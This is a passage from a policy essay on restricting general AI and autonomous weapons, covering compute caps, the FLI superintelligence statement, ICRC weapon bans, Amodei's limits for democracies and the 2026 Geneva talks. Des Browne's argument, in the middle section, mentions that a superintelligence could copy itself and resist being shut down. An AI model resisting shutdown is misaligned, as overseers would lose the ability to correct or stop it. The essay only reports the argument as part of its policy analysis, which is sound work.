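| **Prohibited above** | 10^27 | 10^20 |

Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach the reporting threshold for speed, so it would take about 100,000 to reach the speed limit. Running at that limit, they would use up the total allowance in 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months. No model had used 10^27 operations when he wrote in March 2025.

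He suggests the US government could start by asking companies to halt any training run above the limit, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. Chipmakers would then build controls into their chips so that large clusters need regular permission to keep computing. Later, the United States, China and other chipmaking countries would set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, with the power to raise or lower the limits. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be liable for harm even if they were not at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

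Aguirre admits that the cap is a blunt tool. He thinks it probably won't prevent general AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it is quite low. Its main purpose is to prevent *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he relies on liability and licensing to hold back the rest. The cap would also weaken with time. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with general AI, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 100 in five years, and the agency would have to lower the cap from 10^27 to about 10^25 to keep it equally strict.

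The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Statement on Superintelligence* is much shorter and has no numerical limits. FLI published it in October 2025, with signatories as varied as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have since signed. The statement asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably" (FLI, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as forbidding roughly any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under conditions similar to today's (thezvi, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*).

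The statement's preamble mentions the loss of freedom and civil liberties, but the scientific condition doesn't protect them. Scientists could agree that a superintelligence was safe and controllable even if a dictator controlled it. The only remaining obstacle would be the condition of public support, and a dictator can arrange displays of support.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, wrote *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) for the British defence think tank RUSI. He recommends that Britain prohibit the development of superintelligence on its soil and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. Browne argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, while a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He thinks all governments should in principle be able to agree to a ban, because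 none of them gains from a technology that nobody can control.

That argument holds only while the technology is uncontrollable. If engineers learned to make superintelligence obey its owner, many governments would want it, and the common interest that Browne relies on would disappear. His ban, like the one in the FLI statement, would still allow general AI below superintelligence, which could read a whole country's messages for its police.

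The essay that deals most directly with obedient AI is *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023. Its first argument is about consent. If someone drugs you in an alley and surgically corrects your eyesight, they have wronged you even if the operation succeeds, because they gave you no choice. The essay argues that people who build general AI take a far bigger risk with everyone's lives, without anyone else's agreement.

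The essay then supposes that the AI does exactly what its maker wants. Whether the maker is an authoritarian state, a company that cares mainly about profit, an ideologue, or a kind person with blind spots, the maker's values get an enormous advantage over everyone else's. In the essay's thought experiment, you can start such an AI by pressing a button, but first all eight billion people file past, hear what will happen, and can stop you only by shooting you. The essay suggests you would be dead before the hundredth person. Governments would feel the same way and have more weapons. Even an AI no cleverer than people might give its owner a robot army and a shield against nuclear missiles, so rivals might attack before it was ready. The essay concludes that states will go without general AI only if everyone else does too, and recommends specialised tools instead.

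The first commenter on the essay objected that its argument would apply equally to industrialisation. The commenter also expected companies to sell AI that does whatever the customer wants, so that no single maker's values would win. This second point is a reasonable objection to the idea that one maker could rule the world, which depends on somebody getting very far ahead very quickly. It offers less reassurance about repression, because police ministries would also be customers.

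### Three reasons for delay

One reason to delay is to give institutions time to adapt. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law, and models improve a good deal in that time. With more time, a legislature could write rules for police use, and judges could learn how to check whether the police had followed them. This reason supports a temporary pause, ending on a set date or once certain safeguards are in place. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, favours having governments agree on warning signs now and begin a global pause only when they see them.

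However, anyone who wants to slow general AI to give institutions time must believe that institutions will eventually be able to control how people use it. That contradicts the premise that use can't be controlled once the capability exists, and leaves only the weaker claim that use can't be controlled *yet*. Delay would also do little for people in a dictatorship, where a few more years may improve the surveillance without improving the courts.

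Another reason to slow general AI is that it could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictatorships have often ended because soldiers refused to fire, officials stopped cooperating or the ruler died without an heir whom others would obey. A ruler whose machines carried out every order wouldn't need soldiers or officials, and could leave the machines instructions to follow after his death. *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* considers how democracies might guard against such dangers while keeping AI obedient, and finds none of the ideas very promising. It proposes instead that we spend generations developing AI that obeys no single person or group.

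Because the danger comes from how capable AI is, this reason supports a cap on capability for as long as the danger lasts. Companies could sell any AI below the cap, subject to ordinary law. If the cap kept anyone from getting far ahead, it would also weaken the motive for an arms race. But nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before a ruler can do without people. If a few million copies of something like a competent clerk were enough, a cap set to prevent superintelligence might be far too high.

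Some people refuse to supply the means of abuse, whatever others do. Joy wrote that if he came to believe his software was making the world more dangerous, he would be morally obliged to stop, and he quoted the physicist Hans Bethe's call for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. A government could use general AI to persecute people in fifty years as well as now, so this objection supports a permanent ban, or at least a permanent personal refusal, rather than a delay.

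Refusing to build a technology makes most sense when it has a single, harmful purpose, such as picking dissidents out of a crowd. An engineer who refuses to build general AI also withholds its good uses, such as summarising a hospital's letters. And if only a few people refuse, others will do the work. Brown and Duguid thought individual refusal seemed weak compared with the threat Joy had described.

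### From "cannot be controlled" to "do not build"

People sometimes do control a technology after it exists. Brown and Duguid's example is genetically modified crops, which seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. Soon European regulators had obstructed them, Indian protesters were attacking companies that sold the seeds, and boycotts had begun in Asia. Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize got into other crops. But the companies needed shoppers' money, and shoppers could refuse to buy the food. People can't refuse surveillance in the same way. The example is good evidence that the public can restrain companies, but much weaker evidence that it can restrain a government that doesn't depend on its consent.

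Suppose, though, that nobody could control how governments use general AI. It would still not follow that nobody should build it, because the good uses might outweigh the bad ones, or the bad ones might happen anyway. Let T be the length of a delay in years, and s the share of general AI's benefits that narrower AI could supply in the meantime. Let r be the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of severe abuse, and L the harm from that abuse, measured in years of general AI's benefits. Delay is worth its cost if

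rL > (1 − s)T.

If narrower AI provided none of the benefits in the meantime, a ten-year delay would lose ten years of benefits. If the abuse would be permanent, and as bad as losing 200 years of benefits, the delay would have to reduce its probability by more than 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If people could reverse the abuse, and it was only as bad as losing 20 years of benefits, the reduction would have to be more than 50 points. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the argument for a long delay depends heavily on whether the abuse could become permanent.

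Delaying general AI would mean giving up less if narrower AI could supply many of the same benefits. If it supplied 80% of them, the thresholds would fall from 5 to 1 percentage points and from 50 to 10. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that such "Tool AI" could supply almost everything people want. One of his examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. He also quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought GPT-4 and its contemporaries could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody ever trained a larger model.

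These examples show that s is well above zero, but not that it is close to one. AlphaFold solved a problem that scientists had already defined precisely, and much useful work isn't like that. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". He answers that if people wait, almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards later, but someone who dies in the meantime of a disease that general AI would have cured will not.

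Narrower AI reduces what is lost by delaying general AI, but it also includes many of the tools that a repressive government wants, a problem that Aguirre doesn't solve. Under his definitions, a face-recognition system is neither general nor autonomous, so a developer could train one without registering it or asking permission. An armed drone that hunts people is autonomous but not general, and could stay far below the limits on computing power. National authorities might have to approve a safety case for such systems before release, but those authorities may belong to the government that wants to use the systems. If ordinary tools are enough for severe repression, r is small and the delay achieves little. The second camp's argument is therefore much stronger against the permanent kind of rule that only general AI would make possible than against existing repression.

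Enforcement could even make r negative. If governments license every large cluster of chips, they gain power over everyone who needs one. Aguirre admits that this looks a lot like nationalising computation, though he thinks it safer than governments taking over the most powerful AI itself. He would let regulators monitor how much computing people do but not see their data. That seems a reasonable safeguard in a country with independent courts, but elsewhere a ruler could use the same permits to shut out opponents.

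Barnett, of Mechanize, raised a different objection in a comment under Sharpe's essay, denying that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that each company already has good reason to choose a sensible speed, because an AI that killed everyone would kill its makers too, and the benefits of AI would reach many people besides its makers. He thinks companies race because they disagree about the size of the risk. Even if this argument holds for extinction, it fails for repression, because a ruler who uses AI to crush his opponents gets the benefit while they suffer the harm, so he has no reason to slow down on their behalf.

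Finally, a delay that only some countries observe may be worse than none. Carl Shulman, commenting on the same essay, supported international agreements but opposed an American pause without one. He thought it would narrow the American lead and leave less time for caution when the most dangerous systems arrived. Another commenter, Larks, doubted this, since a rival might feel less hurried and pause too, or might slow down because it had been copying American models. Shulman partly accepted the point about copying but still expected the gap to close. The effect of a one-sided pause on repression would depend on who pauses. If a democracy falls behind, an autocracy may end up with the most capable AI and sell it to other autocracies, whereas a pause by an autocracy would benefit its own citizens even if no other country followed.

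## The third position: limit the uses without a complete ban

The third camp expects general AI to arrive and some governments to abuse it, but thinks people can still limit how many do so and how badly. If a rule stops some police forces from tracking dissidents with AI, dissidents in those countries are better off, even if the rule fails everywhere else.

How much a partial limit achieves depends on which governments accept it. Suppose 60 governments out of 100 accept a limit that prevents 80% of the abuse they would otherwise have committed. If all 100 would have committed the same amount, the limit prevents 48% of the total. But the governments most inclined to abuse AI are the least likely to accept limits. If the 60 would have committed a tenth of the total, the limit prevents 8% of it. The third camp therefore also needs a way to reduce abuse by the other 40, and some of its members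 want to keep advanced chips from those governments or give people better means of protection.

Some harms also depend on crossing a threshold. If a ruler needs only 100,000 armed drones to rule without soldiers, a limit that cuts his fleet from ten million to one million does not weaken his hold on power. The third camp's argument therefore works better for harms that grow with each victim than for the permanent dictatorship that worries the second camp.

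### The Red Cross proposal

The most detailed plan for limiting autonomous weapons is the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper that proposes banning two kinds and restricting the rest. It bases these limits on the fact that whoever activates such a weapon does not choose the particular target. The weapon's sensors compare what they detect with a *target profile*, such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of vehicle, and the weapon strikes whatever matches. By this definition, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon because it explodes under anyone who steps on it. A commander therefore has to judge, before activating the weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active.

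A commander cannot make that judgement about a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, and the ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. The first ban would therefore cover weapons whose behaviour their users cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC thinks this would probably rule out weapons that keep learning after activation, and certain swarms, whose drones can behave together in ways nobody designed.

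The second ban would cover weapons that target people. The law of war protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and it protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A person who is a lawful target can become protected in seconds, and noticing the change often takes human judgement, whereas a missile in flight stays a lawful target until it lands.

Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. A school that soldiers have occupied would not qualify, because it becomes an ordinary school again when they leave. The rules would also limit how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many times it strikes. They would allow its use only where there are no civilians or civilian property. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it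 off in time. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

Some warships have guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The target profile is a small object approaching the ship at very high speed. The crew can switch the system on for an hour when the ship is in danger, over a few kilometres of empty sea, while an operator stands ready to stop it. Hardly anything except a missile would fit the profile there, so the captain can judge the possible strikes in advance, and the system would be legal. The same system would be illegal if the ship were in a harbour next to an airport.

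An army might send a drone into a city to attack enemy fighters. In one afternoon, it might scan 2,000 people, of whom 10 are fighters. If it recognises 99% of fighters and mistakes 0.5% of civilians for fighters, it will select about 10 fighters and about 10 civilians. About half of its targets will be civilians, even though it classifies more than 99% of people correctly, because civilians far outnumber fighters. A shorter flight would reduce the number of victims but not the proportion who are civilians, since the drone would scan fewer people of both kinds. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why someone might want to ban this weapon outright but only restrict the ship's guns.

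The proposal would restrict armies less than a complete ban would. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under live supervision. The ICRC warns that armies are now using them against more kinds of targets and in more places, so this advantage may not last.

Like the Geneva draft, the paper does little directly about repression, because it leaves aside police use. It also leaves aside software that only recommends targets to a person. Its proposal might still help indirectly. If armies could not develop drones that hunt people, police forces would have no military model to buy. They could adapt civilian drones themselves, but that would take some skill and money.

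### Amodei's limits for democracies

Amodei starts from repression. Like the second camp, he fears that machines will carry out orders that people would refuse, and he describes four tools that worry him most:

- *Fully autonomous weapons.* A swarm of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army, or follow every citizen around.
- *Surveillance.* Powerful AI might break into any computer, read all the world's electronic messages, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
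- *Propaganda.* An AI agent that got to know someone over several years could use what it learned to shape their opinions.
- *Strategic decision-making.* A "virtual Bismarck" could advise a ruler on diplomacy and war, and on how best to use the other three tools.

Amodei's rule for democracies is to use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would therefore completely ban mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda. He thinks the Fourth Amendment to the US constitution, which restricts searches, probably would not stop the government from recording every conversation on every street corner. In the past such recordings would have been of little use because nobody could have sorted through so many, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil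 liberties laws against this, or even a constitutional amendment.

He would allow democracies to use the other two tools under strict oversight, because they may need them for defence. Drones have been essential to Ukraine, and he expects they would be essential to Taiwan. His main fear is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that other branches of government might have to share oversight with the executive.

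The two proposals cover different things, and they disagree about one of them.

| Use | ICRC | Amodei, for democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | Allowed, with restrictions | Allowed, with oversight |
| Drones that attack people in war | Prohibited | Not ruled out, with oversight |
| Mass surveillance at home | Not covered | Prohibited |
| Mass propaganda at home | Not covered | Prohibited |
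| AI advice on strategy | Not covered | Allowed, with oversight |

They disagree about drones that attack people because Amodei fears that a democracy without the best weapons would lose to an autocracy that has them. But he does want an international taboo, and he suggests that some offensive uses of autonomous weapons and some large-scale surveillance and propaganda with powerful AI should count as crimes against humanity.

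Because a government could ignore a taboo, he also wants democracies to stop selling chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to the Chinese state. He says China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips, and that somebody will probably build powerful AI within that time. Because each generation of AI can help to build the next, whoever leads at that point may be very hard to catch. He also objects to a balance of power, because several autocracies could deter one another while each used its own AI to crush opposition at home, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

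In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Chip controls are meant to slow it in some countries, but this is largely consistent with his view, because a worldwide pause needs China's agreement, while a refusal to sell chips needs only the agreement of the few countries that make them. He hopes the delay will give democracies a few years to build AI more carefully and still stay ahead. But the controls would do little about existing repression. As he notes, China already uses AI to watch the Uyghurs, and it does so with the chips it has.

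### Speeding up protection

Laws and export controls are meant to limit dangerous uses. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) suggests also changing the order in which technologies arrive. Funders and regulators would delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and speed up those that reduce it. Dafoe is a co-author, although his account of military competition supports the first camp. The two views are compatible, because people may be able to influence what comes first even if competition means that somebody eventually builds everything useful.

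Anders Sandberg, another co-author, gives the example of vaccines, which could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas if people had invented them before they began long sea voyages. *Differential Technology Development* describes three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, like the code locks the United States began putting on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Defensive technologies reduce the harm it does without changing it. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, offer the same benefit with less risk.

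Solar power also shows that deliberate support can change how fast a technology develops. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. Suppose drones that shoot down other drones follow the same curve, and each now costs four times as much as the drone it destroys. Six doublings would cut its price to about a quarter (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26), so defending would cost roughly the same as attacking. But if production of attack drones also doubles six times, with the same price drop per doubling, defence will still cost four times as much, so investment in defence helps only if defence improves faster than attack.

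Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar programme called d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) adds the condition that protection should not give more power to a central authority and should work "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". He imagines an epidemic in 2042 in which people carry pocket air testers that detect the virus. Thousands of devices share their readings, and cryptography prevents misuse of the data. A government could also fight an epidemic by tracking everybody's movements, but it would still have the tracking system afterwards.

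In an earlier essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin feared that with AI a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, could control a whole country. In the past, rulers of large empires could not watch everyone and had to rely on local officials, so there were always places where people had some freedom in practice.

Protective technology has an advantage over a ban because a single funder can start it, whereas a ban needs nearly everyone to join. But Sandberg describes two limits. The first is that differential development works best when a technology has direct effects that people can foresee, and less well for general-purpose technologies. General AI is an extreme case. The same model that helps a phone company find and repair flaws in its software also helps the secret police exploit them. The second limit is that people misjudge even narrow technologies. In the 1960s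 Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber.

The approach also fails when one side's gain is the other's loss, because the losing side will oppose it. A ruler and his opponents are in this position. Encrypted messaging protects dissidents only by keeping information from the ruler, so he has a strong reason to ban it. Protective technology therefore seems more promising against epidemics, criminals and foreign attackers than against a person's own government.

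Defences may also arrive too late. Buterin says the criticism he found most compelling was that general AI might be only three years away, so governments would have to slow the dangerous technology as well. His first response is legal liability, above all for people who use AI to cause harm, but also for companies that develop it or offer it as a service. If liability proved too weak, he would follow the second camp's recommendation in an emergency. He would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would apply to all the chips at once, so nobody could use the system to shut out a particular opponent, which was a danger with Aguirre's permits.

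### The policy for general AI

Together, these proposals would let companies continue to develop general AI while governments limit its uses, send in outside auditors, control exports and invest in defences such as encryption. Each measure covers a weakness in another. Suppose a police force buys a general AI model, and the law forbids it to search private messages without a warrant. The law achieves little if nobody can see what officers ask the model to do, so independent auditors compare the log of searches with the warrants. If they find 10,000 searches and only 400 warrants, a court has evidence to consider. If a neighbouring country's ruler would never admit auditors, export controls can limit that government's access to the model. Encryption gives people in both countries some protection if the other measures fail.

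Companies would face scrutiny too. Amodei, whose own company has applied two such limits, argues that ordinary corporate governance exists to protect shareholders and is unlikely to be enough for companies with so much power. He suggests that they publicly promise, for example, not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

Unlike the second position, this policy doesn't make anyone wait for the benefits of general AI. But it leaves the capability in place, so a government can begin the abuse the day after it repeals the limit. The limit may also have gaps from the start. Buterin expects that any safety rule a government passes will by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. If auditors check the police but not military intelligence, a government that wants to read everyone's messages will give the job to military intelligence.

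### Would limits legitimise the weapons?

A campaigner for a complete ban could object that a treaty with limits would make autonomous weapons respectable. Once it was clearly legal to use them against radars and warships, armies could order them in bulk, and manufacturers would have a reason to lobby for looser rules. The ICRC's own view of past treaties also seems to favour banning all autonomous weapons early. It says the most successful treaties banned weapons before anyone had used them in battle, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995.

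The history of landmines suggests that restrictions need not prevent a ban. States agreed on some restrictions in 1980 and added stricter ones in 1996, such as fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long mines stay active. A year later, most states decided that these were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. This is only one case, and it doesn't show that the restrictions helped to bring about the ban. An earlier ban might have saved many lives. But a complete ban on autonomous weapons is not available at present, as the objection assumes it is. Missile defence also doesn't need a treaty to make it respectable, because navies already rely on it.

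The objection has more force for weapons that depend on software. An anti-vehicle mine normally needs far more weight than a footstep to set it off, so states could ban mines aimed at people and keep anti-vehicle mines. But an army might install new software to turn a drone that recognises trucks into one that recognises people, and could convert a whole fleet in a day. A treaty that allows drones to target trucks would leave armies with a large stock of weapons that are nearly able to target people. Sandberg notes that developers have made dazzling weapons that may partly circumvent even the ban on blinding lasers, where the difference between banned and permitted weapons is physical. For the Red Cross proposal to work, inspectors would probably need to examine a weapon's software, or the weapon would need sensors too crude to pick out a person.

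### When human control becomes a button press

Another worry is that armies would satisfy a requirement for human control by having someone press a button. If one operator supervises 40 drones and each proposes a strike every ten minutes, the operator must review 240 proposals an hour, which leaves 15 seconds for each. The operator will probably approve nearly all of them because there is no time to check whether the computer is right, but legally a person will have made every decision.

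The Red Cross proposal does not fully solve this, because it leaves out systems that only recommend targets. For autonomous weapons, though, approval would not be enough, since the user would also need to be able to understand the weapon, follow what is happening and intervene in time. The ICRC adds that if a weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may already require the commander to use a slower one that would endanger fewer civilians. The phrase "to the maximum extent feasible" weakens the proposal, because an army that builds a very fast weapon can then say that supervision was not feasible.

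A treaty or national law could instead set a minimum time for each decision. If a proper check takes five minutes, one person can make 12 an hour, and the 40 drones need 20 operators instead of one. Armies would dislike the expense, but the extra people are part of the protection. *My techno-optimism* describes the "human in the loop" as a check on dictators. Twenty operators might refuse to fire if they can see on their screens that the targets are a crowd of demonstrators, which one operator looking only at a list of numbers will not know.

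Armies may also undermine a safeguard they resent. The code locks on American nuclear weapons were compulsory, but Sandberg reports that the military was slow to install them and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Enforcing rules about human control would therefore require outside inspectors to watch operators at work and test whether they reject false targets.

### Democracies may not stay democratic

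Amodei's plan gives powerful weapons to democracies and relies on laws to stop them from using those weapons at home. But an elected leader who gained control of the legislature and the courts could change those laws in a few weeks and still have the drones. Amodei accepts much of this. He says that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, and compares armed democracies to an immune system, which we need but which can turn on the body. Joy used the same comparison a quarter of a century earlier as a reason not to build such defences.

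Amodei replies that democracies have no other way to hold off autocracies. This is a good reason to have some defences, but not every kind. Guns that shoot down missiles protect a country from its neighbours and are nearly useless against a demonstration. A swarm that can find and kill individual people works equally well against an invading army and against the opposition. If a democracy can defend itself with weapons like the guns, its citizens have less to fear from a future leader, whatever he does to the law. If it needs weapons like the swarm, they have to rely on oversight that the leader cannot easily remove, such as a rule that the weapons will not operate without codes from officials he can neither appoint nor dismiss.

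## Is a ban on autonomous weapons out of reach?

Step 1 of the argument is that states cannot reach an effective ban on autonomous weapons. The main evidence is the Geneva talks, where governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade without starting to negotiate a treaty. Other talks will fail in the same way if something about the weapons prevents agreement, but a different forum or a narrower ban might succeed if the obstacle was a few governments blocking what most others wanted.

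### How the talks reached 2026

In 2013 the parties to the CCW decided to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place each year from 2014 to 2016. They then set up the expert group that has handled the subject since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A review conference in December 2021 could not agree to open negotiations because Russia, the United States and other countries objected. News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that campaigners gave up hope of progress in the CCW and wanted a separate treaty process like the one for landmines.

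In November 2023 the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the UN General Assembly, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The resolution did little more than ask the Secretary-General to report on states' views. Two weeks later the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told its expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years.

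During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states in favour of moving to negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By September it was 76, including a majority of the parties to the CCW (70 of 128).

The group adopted its final text by consensus on the night of 4 September. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, a description the American delegation said had "long eluded" the group. It also states that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, that complying with it requires human control and judgement, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

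Russia and the United States insisted on late changes to the draft. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version leaves out ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, and every reference to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* adds that the two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

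The deleted parts would have been the easiest to apply. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, so repeating it changes little. If the text had required weapons to be predictable, an army could have tested a drone against that requirement before buying it, and a court could later have asked to see the results. The Red Cross told a UN meeting the following week that its two proposed bans, on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people, had also had broad support but were left out of the final text.

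### The vote and the November conference

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted again, and 163 states approved a resolution that called for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The number in favour had hardly changed since 2023, although the new text asked for much more. The United States had voted for the milder 2023 resolution. India had voted against it but was not among the opponents this time.

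The 163 states were 97% of those that voted for or against. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the CCW decides by consensus. If each of its 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance that none objected would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. This is only illustrative, because governments influence one another, but it shows how hard consensus is to reach even when each party is very likely to agree.

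The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules and finishing them within a year. The United States instead proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026). Russia objected on the first day to the agenda and to the participation of observers, including the European Union. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and spent the whole week in informal talks (quoted in Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

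Negotiators reached a compromise under which the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", and Rauf said that Russia had the words "prohibitions and restrictions" removed. The group may recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and according to A News this could include a binding protocol. So the CCW could still produce a treaty, but any one party can block it.

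### Who blocked, who supported and who hedged

Russia did the most to block a stronger outcome. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russian delegation had stalled deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Some of the obstruction had little to do with autonomous weapons. Excélsior reported before the conference that Russia was fighting over procedure to prevent the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. To that extent, the failure reflects the war and the CCW's voting rule and doesn't show whether states could ever agree on the weapons.

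The American and Russian objections to binding rules do concern the weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* says both prefer national guidelines, and Russia told the September meeting that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. Under that approach, Russia could comply by approving a whole flight in advance, and the United States by approving each strike.

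Other large countries avoided committing themselves. China told the same meeting that it wanted a "mutually acceptable" mandate. According to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in Excélsior, China deliberately keeps its position ambiguous, saying it will support a binding instrument when conditions have matured. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technologies or obstructing legitimate research.

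Press accounts of the European position conflict. The Guardian's report, as Antena 3 relays it, says European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. It also says Britain, France and Germany opposed a binding law, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey. National statements in the United Nations transcript of the September meeting explain part of the conflict. Austria, Ireland and Norway asked for a mandate to negotiate, and Switzerland said it wanted a legally binding instrument. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but offered to work towards whatever could win consensus. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be legally binding, and Britain asked for a way forward with broad support.

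Britain, France and Germany had not ruled out a treaty in September, and none of them voted against the October resolution, though their positions may have hardened by November. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes France as seeking a mix of binding and non-binding rules at the conference. Most likely, the three governments would accept binding rules if the main military powers did, but will not press for rules that those powers reject.

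Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at a summit of Pacific countries during the same week. The American delegation in Geneva said that the two leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. This is one side's account, and the United States still would not commit to a treaty. Joe Biden and Xi set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But they gave up little by agreeing, because neither government had wanted to hand that decision to a machine, whereas a promise about drones would restrict weapons that both armies are trying to improve.

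### What armies already use

A weapon is harder to ban once armies depend on it. Accounts of how much armies already depend on autonomous weapons differ widely, partly because people use the term for machines that leave very different decisions to a person.

The best-documented autonomous weapons are old. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late twentieth century, flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Its users choose the area but not the radar, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the Geneva wording. The guns that defend warships from missiles can also qualify. These systems help explain why *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". That does not mean machines routinely choose which people to kill.

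In Ukraine, a pilot typically steers a drone by watching its video feed. Because jamming can cut the link, developers have added software that steers the drone autonomously for the last part of its flight, after the pilot has marked a target, so a person still chooses what to hit. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one. Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators, but expect people to keep deciding what to strike.

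The Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* also says activists believe that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places, though not widely. NPR says that people remain in control for now, though very remotely. Neither report identifies a specific attack in which a machine chose its own human target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the human operator of a remotely operated drone may make all decisions about targets and force, so a drone attack alone is not evidence of autonomy.

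The most famous example, the Kargu-2 drones in Libya, is weak evidence that autonomous weapons have already killed people. A UN panel wrote that the drones' users had programmed them to attack without a data link, but it did not establish that any of them had selected and killed anyone. The Turkish manufacturer later said that an operator has to approve each attack.

AI is much more common in the software that proposes targets. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used such systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. It also reports that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so each officer may have had more time per target, but the speed raises doubts about how carefully people checked the proposals. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would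 not cover these systems if a person approved each strike.

A ban on autonomous weapons would also not cover most of the drones that kill civilians today. In Sudan, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths this year, according to UN figures cited by NPR. People generally controlled these drones, so even a ban that everyone obeyed would have saved few of the victims.

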